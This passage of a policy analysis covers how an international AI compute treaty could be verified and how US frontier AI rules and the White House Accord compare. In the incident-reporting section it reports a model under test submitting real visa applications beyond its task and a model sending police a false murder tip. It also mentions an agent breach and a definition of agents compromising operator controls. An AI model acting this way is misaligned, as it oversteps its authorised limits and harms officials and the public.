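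Records of workloads show what the chips in a declared data centre did, but they can't reveal an undeclared data centre. The operator declares each job, and inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether they get the same result. If a forbidden run left 100 false entries and inspectors reran 3% of all entries, they would have about a 95% chance of checking at least one false entry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

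Chips could also report their own location and use, or stop working unless someone renewed a licence. Governments would then need fewer inspectors. But a state that holds the chips can tamper with them, and owners can refuse to update the software on old ones. Devices outside the chips could measure power and network traffic instead. Remote reporting also raises suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

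Interviews and whistleblowers can expose research and plans that satellite images don't show. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for a rival to notice if many disappeared into a government project. Their draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Even so, a small team of loyal staff in an authoritarian state could keep its work secret for a long time.

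| Method | Readiness | Secrets it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Feasible for new chips; slow for old ones | How many chips a state has, and where an enemy could strike them |
| Satellite and energy data | Available now; weak below 10 MW | Little beyond a site's size and level of activity |
| Inspection | Available now | Equipment, layout and possibly military work |
| Workload records | Still under research | Training code and data, unless inspectors have only restricted access |
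| Hardware-based reporting | Two to five years for versions secure enough to use between rival states, by a 2024 estimate | The location and use of every chip |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Available now, where people can speak safely | Anything the person knows |

Many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible in 2024, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater physical access could often make up for this. Governments can therefore let foreign inspectors in now and risk exposing secrets, or wait for tools that reveal less while algorithms improve and violations become harder to find.

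Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. Suppose satellites, sales records and whistleblowers each have a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A state that disguised the site as a military base might defeat both the satellites and the sales records, which would lower the chance towards 40%.

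### Three proposals

Researchers have been drafting such agreements since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a global moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The three proposals below differ mainly in how much they would forbid. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numbers for the agency.

| | MIRI draft | Agency modelled on the IAEA | Warning agreement |
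|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Training above 10²⁴ operations; further training of existing models above 10²³ | Training above 10²⁷; computing faster than 10²⁰ operations a second | Undeclared or unmonitored runs above an agreed size |
| Allowed under supervision | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Training above 10²⁵, or computing faster than 10¹⁸ a second, with a licence | Large runs that a state declares in advance |
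| Main check | Registers and inspectors inside data centres | Reports from the chips to the agency | Declarations and monitoring |
| Changing the limit | At once for 30 days; then the leading states must agree | The agency can lower it | The two governments would have to agree |

The MIRI draft is the strictest and most complete. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre. States would register these chips within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each supervised run in writing. The draft would also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

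A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours of an order, up to 20 times a year in each country. Penalties would include extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, a state could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, even in a country that never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

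The draft treaty's enforcement terms would work much better against small states than against the United States and China, whose race the treaty is meant to stop. Those two countries would form its executive council, which decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. The other could then rely on its own intelligence and act alone, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

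In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency comes closest to the institution that Finland and Norway want states to explore. Companies would report their computing to both their own government and the agency, and eventually the chips would send reports directly. The limits would be legally binding in each member state, and members would restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members. Koopmanschap and Barten also list remote off-switches among the agency's measures, but they list no method for finding hidden data centres. This omission matters less with a limit of 10²⁷, because the 290,000 chips needed to reach it are hard to hide. But after three years of threefold annual gains, a state could get the same capability from about 11,000 chips.

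The warning agreement in *Proving the Negative* would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but would not limit the size of the runs. Although this would not stop a race, it could reduce the fear of a sudden breakthrough. The two governments would also gain experience with inspections before they had to rely on them to check compliance with a limit.

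### Objections

The most common objection is that a determined state could hide a project. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000-chip run. Some people worry about underwater data centres, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed for frontier training. A treaty that misses some violations can still be useful if cheating is slow and risky enough to deter most governments. But this reply is weak if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, because one success could then outweigh many failed attempts.

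Distributed training would make chips easier to hide. A state could spread the 29,000 chips across 290 containers, none of which would look unusual from above. Training normally needs very fast links between chips, but researchers are finding ways to use slower ones. To counter this, the MIRI draft would treat connected chips as one cluster and ban research on training methods that would escape monitoring. The register is a better safeguard, because the state still has to get 29,000 chips, however widely it spreads them.

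Inference-time computing, which is the computing used to run a finished model, is a harder problem. A model can often solve more difficult tasks if it uses more computing to work on them, and a limit on training doesn't affect this. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because it wasn't obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance superintelligence much by themselves. That assumption looks much less safe now. In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development.

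Aguirre's limit on computing speed would catch some of this use. It corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed, and some data centres are already larger. But inspectors couldn't tell from speed alone whether a million people were asking for recipes or a thousand agents were designing a new model. They would need to know what the model was doing, which could expose users' private data.

Espionage is a more serious worry than it was in nuclear arms control. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who repeats part of a training run may see its code and data. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take data away, and allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. *Proving the Negative* warns that better AI analysis will extract more secrets from the same measurements, so improving verification this way can make espionage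 easier. Governments could start by counting chips and measuring power use, which reveal relatively little, and accept more uncertainty about whether states are complying.

Other critics fear that a treaty would concentrate power. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could change the agreement without the other members' vote, and governments would track individual researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a strong reply to people who trust the companies, but countries like Kenya and Brazil would still have no say in the rules. The draft lets the United States and China add other states to the council, but a fairer treaty would guarantee other states some seats from the start.

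A limit would also delay benefits, such as new medicines. Fist and colleagues, writing for the think tank IFP, aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models and makes exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology. But its limit was below the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model of late 2024, so it would mean giving up far more than a limit of 10²⁷ would. A government that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to give up that much.

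The leading states may refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement yet. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might work, but China answered November's chip rules by threatening countermeasures. The United States, which is ahead, has little reason to let China monitor it if it believes its lead will be decisive.

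Researchers from the United States and China are at least working together on how to check compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes ways to turn safety promises into claims that each side can check, and discusses how to develop checking methods that both would trust. The two governments could try such methods in an ordinary data centre running an open-weight model. Neither would have to accept a limit first, and a failed test would give away very little.

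## Telling state-led cooperation from industry-backed and industry-opposed regulation

A treaty limiting frontier AI would still need domestic laws that bind the companies training the models. Those companies have endorsed some rules, opposed others, and occasionally done both with the same bill. A measure's terms are a better guide to what it will do than the labels "industry-backed" or "opposed by Big Tech" that news reports often use.

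### Five questions

1. Who drafted it? Whoever writes the text decides what to leave out.
2. Who is bound? The duties may fall on states, on every developer above a certain size, or only on companies that sign.
3. Who checks? A company may find it easier to influence an auditor it chooses and pays than a public inspector.
4. What happens on breach? The answer ranges from bad publicity to a fine or a ban on sales.
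5. Who can change it? Companies can often rewrite their own pledge in an afternoon, but they have to persuade a legislature to change a statute.

In state-led cooperation, governments draft the text and make promises to each other, as the United States and China did with their incident channel, whereas in regulation a government imposes duties on companies. A voluntary pledge can look like either if a president signs it.

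A company's support for a measure is weak evidence that the measure is good. The company may think the measure is wise, but it may also already comply with it or expect it to hurt a competitor more. Opposition is just as ambiguous, since a company may object because a measure is badly drafted or because it would work. Suppose half of all proposed measures are good, and a company supports 60% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Its support for a particular measure then raises the chance that the measure is good from 50% to only about 55%.

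The table applies the questions to eight measures. For SB 813 and AB 1405 it describes the 2025 bill texts.

| Measure | Who drafted it | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens on breach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | State senator Scott Wiener, with campaign groups | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Outside auditors and the attorney general | Lawsuits, with fines tied to the cost of training | Legislature; a state agency could update the thresholds |
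| SB 53, California (2025) | Wiener, drawing on an expert report for the governor | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | State emergency office receives reports; no compulsory audit | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Legislature |
| SB 813, California | State senator Jerry McNerney, using an idea from the non-profit Fathom | Developers that volunteer for certification | Private bodies approved by the state | Loss of certification | Legislature; the private bodies set detailed standards |
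| AB 1405, California | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | AI auditors | State agency that registers them | Reports of misconduct to the state | Legislature |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes; the governor negotiated changes | Large frontier developers | New office in the state's financial regulator | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Legislature; the office can issue rules |
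| SB 315, Illinois | State legislators | Frontier developers | Safety auditors | Liability under state law | Legislature |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Companies that sign | EU AI Office | No fine under the code, but the AI Act's fines still apply | EU AI Office, through regular reviews |
| White House Accord (2026) | Authorship not public; written in the companies' voice | Six companies, without legal force | Their own teams and boards, and auditors they hire | Nothing specified | The signatories |

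The EU code and the Accord are both voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign the code must still show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act. No law imposes a similar duty on companies that refuse to sign the Accord.

SB 813 and AB 1405 address a weakness in every scheme that relies on auditors: somebody has to decide who is competent to audit. California has since enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The briefing names Illinois as the state that requires safety audits.

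### What the companies did

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made several changes, including limits on the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

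Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it, while trade groups including the Chamber of Progress lobbied against it. OpenAI asked him to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

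New York's RAISE Act is a clearer example of how lobbying can change a law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies objected, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to SB 53 before she signed it in December. The new version cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the bar on release. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support after these changes, so their endorsements don't show that the industry backed the original bill.

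Most leading Western developers signed the EU code in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Individual developers' positions on SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 315 are less clear.

Companies and investors have also put money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political action committee with over $100 million in commitments. It opposes strict state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The label "industry-backed" can therefore hide disagreement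 between developers.

US federal lobbying totals don't show how much each company spent lobbying on frontier AI. In 2024 Meta reported over $24 million, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million, but Meta also lobbies on subjects such as children's safety and advertising.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

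The one-page text contains four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and fix any problems
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
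- put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's wording. The first commitment responds directly to the Hugging Face breach, and it covers internal models because it applies during training.

The Accord doesn't specify what an auditor must test or what result would stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. A company could hire a friendly auditor, ask a narrow question and truthfully announce that an outsider had found its controls adequate.

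Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". The Accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could perhaps act if a company falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its controls, because American law forbids deceptive business practices. Such a case would not penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor.

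The administration has at least followed up. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed several dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
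| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

As with the Seoul frameworks, outsiders will find it easier to see whether a company has met the deadline than to judge the quality of the result. The companies have stressed the need for auditing standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Through the forum, Microsoft could help shape standards for the pledge even though it didn't sign.

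### The order to report incidents

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office.

Its first case arrived within days. Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model should have filled in a practice form but found the real one online when the practice form failed to load. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

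The Force responded on 9 October with a statement that all companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the damage. It called this process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and reported that officials regarded the statement as a mandate. They noted, however, that it left enforcement and possible penalties unclear.

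The statement does not appear to create a legal duty. The US federal government normally needs an act of Congress, or an agency regulation issued under one, to impose a general reporting duty on private companies, and the statement cites neither. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the Accord, but the Accord's four commitments do not include reporting incidents to the government.

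The Force's later actions support this reading. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to build a system for companies to report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that two days later Clayton was still explaining why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory.

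The federal practices for handling incidents, published on 16 October, are also voluntary, but their definition of a "control incident" may still be useful to lawmakers. It covers cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's planted instructions. A rule based on this wording would cover the Hugging Face breach but might not require a company to report an agent that a criminal had tricked into stealing data.

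A company would still be unwise to ignore the Force. Its members include the head of the FTC, and the administration has shown that it can restrict who uses a new model. But this pressure depends on who is in office, and a company can't know in advance what it must report or by when.

State law can fill only part of the gap. Under SB 53, reportable incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI adds that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. A reporting law can miss the most important incident of the year if it defines "incident" too narrowly.

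### Federal law and state law

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The companies' main federal goal has been pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They argue that following 50 sets of rules is expensive. But pre-emption can remove strong state rules and leave little in their place.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to act without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the FTC asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed statement that certain state laws conflict with federal regulation.

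None of these actions is a statute, and a president can't repeal a state law by order. A court could strike down a state law if it conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution. But the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a state change its law. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC, a privacy group, said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

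The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill's original version would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft by the two members would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

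On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). For example, if the federal act gave companies seven days to report an incident, a state could require a report within three days, but a state law that allowed 15 would be overridden. Trahan's new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

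The midterm elections have made a stronger bill more likely to pass the House. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of its 435 seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would still need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Any federal law before 2029 will therefore probably need Republican support.

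Views on pre-emption don't strictly follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks but opposes broadly overriding state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying at a debate on 1 December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (PYMNTS) reports that the National Governors Association called for a similar division of labour in November.

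### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. Critics who apply it to AI argue that developers know more than officials do, use that knowledge to shape the rules, and then gain because the rules impose costs that smaller rivals can't bear.

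The claim about knowledge is mostly right. OpenAI had the logs of the Hugging Face breach, and outside investigators depended on them. But a government can narrow the gap by hiring experts, as Britain has done, and developers don't always know what their own models are doing. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security company executive.

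There is also good evidence that developers shape the rules. New York's final law was much closer to what developers wanted than the bill legislators had passed. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and the final AI Act didn't treat them that way. Other companies and some governments wanted the same outcome, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI caused it.

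Developers have also lost several important fights. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws almost unanimously. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. These losses suggest that the industry does not control its regulators.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that developers gain from costs their rivals can't afford. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 25% for one that earns $20 million. A rule that applied equally to both would help the larger company.

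The main American laws avoid this by exempting small developers. SB 53 reserves most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, so $5 million would be at most 1% of their revenue. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes most companies. A training run that size needs about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, which would cost about $140 million to rent at $2 per chip per hour. A developer that reached the threshold could probably afford to write a safety framework and file reports.

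Small companies could still suffer indirectly. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. His concern is more convincing for the hundreds of state bills on subjects such as age checks and chatbots than for the few laws limited to frontier developers. CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 deserves more scepticism, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

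Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the American measures in the table, which suggests that strict rules don't mainly protect the largest developers. The better-supported worry is that companies will obtain weak rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture, and the experts were mainly concerned about missing, weak or lopsided regulation. The Accord fits that pattern well, because the companies choose their own auditors and help set the standards.

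Even a company's proposal for binding rules can leave out what the rules need in order to work. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes audits and evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised it as a list of obligations with "unstated prerequisites". A legislature could adopt every item, and the law still wouldn't work until someone met those prerequisites.

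### The competitiveness argument

Opponents of regulation often say that it will let another country, usually China, take the lead in AI. This is true only if the rules slow the developers that obey them, foreign rivals do not slow down as well, and the difference is large enough to change who leads.

Rules can delay products. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A rule that required a six-month wait before every release would be a serious burden in such a fast-moving field. But publishing a framework or reporting an accident takes far less time. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and developers in the state released several stronger models in the months that followed. Those releases are only weak evidence about the effect of heavier rules such as licences.

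Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries if the United States slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He is probably right that China wouldn't pause just because the United States did, but Chinese developers already have to pass a security assessment before offering many public services. Kupor also wants companies to test their products and report problems, and he thinks the government should be able to verify their safety claims. Competitiveness is therefore a stronger argument against a unilateral pause than against audits or incident reports.

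Chip export licences may affect the US lead much more than a 15-day deadline for reporting accidents. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. If each chip were about as fast as an H100, they could support around 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time.

Supporters of regulation sometimes argue the opposite, that good rules will help a country win by building trust. This could be true in markets such as health care, where buyers want proof of safety, but there is little evidence yet that such trust has changed which country leads. Europe isn't clear evidence for either side because it had fewer leading developers than the United States before the AI Act existed. The Act can't have caused that gap, though it might make it harder to close.

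Some companies oppose state laws, saying they would hurt competitiveness, but support an international agreement in principle because it would also bind foreign rivals. They may be sincere, but they may also prefer the agreement because it is much less likely to happen soon.

### Where the categories mix

Many measures are partly state-led and partly industry-led. Britain's AISI is a government body, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments to lead, though their companies would have to follow the resulting rules. The Seoul commitments and the Accord are company promises that governments arranged and announced.

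Congress could make the Accord binding by writing its four commitments into law, as California did with safety frameworks. Legislators would then have to specify what the companies left out, such as who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad result.

Companies sometimes need a government's help to cooperate without antitrust risk. The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly and establish standards, but plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress could give the companies a limited exemption from antitrust law and have public officials attend their discussions, or it could set the pace of development itself so that the companies wouldn't need to agree on one.
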